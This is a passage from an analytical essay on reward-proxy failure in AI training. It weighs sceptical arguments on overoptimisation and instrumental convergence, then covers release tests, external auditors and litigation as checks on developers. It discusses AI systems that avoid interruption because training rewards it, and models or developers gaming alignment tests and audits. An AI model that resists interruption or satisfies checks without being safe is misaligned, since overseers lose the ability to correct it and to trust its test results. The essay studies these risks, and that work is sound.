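The best sceptical reply to Maier and colleagues is that not knowing how the errors behave doesn't justify treating the worst case as the default. The theorems they rely on cover particular distributions, some of them benign. The true reward fell in only about a fifth of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Developers also collect new judgments and retrain instead of optimising one fixed proxy for ever, which greatly reduced overoptimisation in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

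Philosophers have also challenged instrumental convergence. David Thorstad argued in 2024 that the leading theorems about power-seeking don't establish that AI systems are likely to seek power. In 2025 Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argued that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal hasn't failed to pursue any goal it still has.

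This last objection may not help much with trained systems. If policies that avoid interruption earn higher scores, training will favour them whether or not rationality requires it. No general theorem can settle how often that happens, because it depends on the tasks and on what developers notice.

Maier and colleagues therefore give a good reason for caution, because even a modest chance of an irreversible loss matters, but they don't show that the loss is likely. Christiano's forecast also depends on judgments about how fast AI will improve and how well people will respond, which don't follow from the theory of proxy failure.

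### What disciplines AI developers now

John and colleagues expect proxies to be more reliable when the regulator is itself under pressure. An AI developer is the regulator of its models, so on their view the reliability of its proxies depends partly on what pressures the developer faces.

Release standards have had some effect. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. This resembles the proxy cascade, since a decision near the top overrode whatever the training rewards had favoured. But OpenAI was applying its own standards. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that month. If a developer keeps adjusting models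 until one passes the same tests, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety.

Outside auditors could make the results harder to influence. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of that month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Auditors also have to rely on tests and records, so a developer might learn to satisfy the audit without making its models safer.

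Courts depend less on a developer's cooperation. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. A large judgment would give every developer a reason to spend more on control. But lawsuits usually follow harm that someone can identify and trace, just as American drug law became stricter after visible poisonings. If a failure would be irreversible, the checks have to work before release, when developers and auditors have only proxies to go by.
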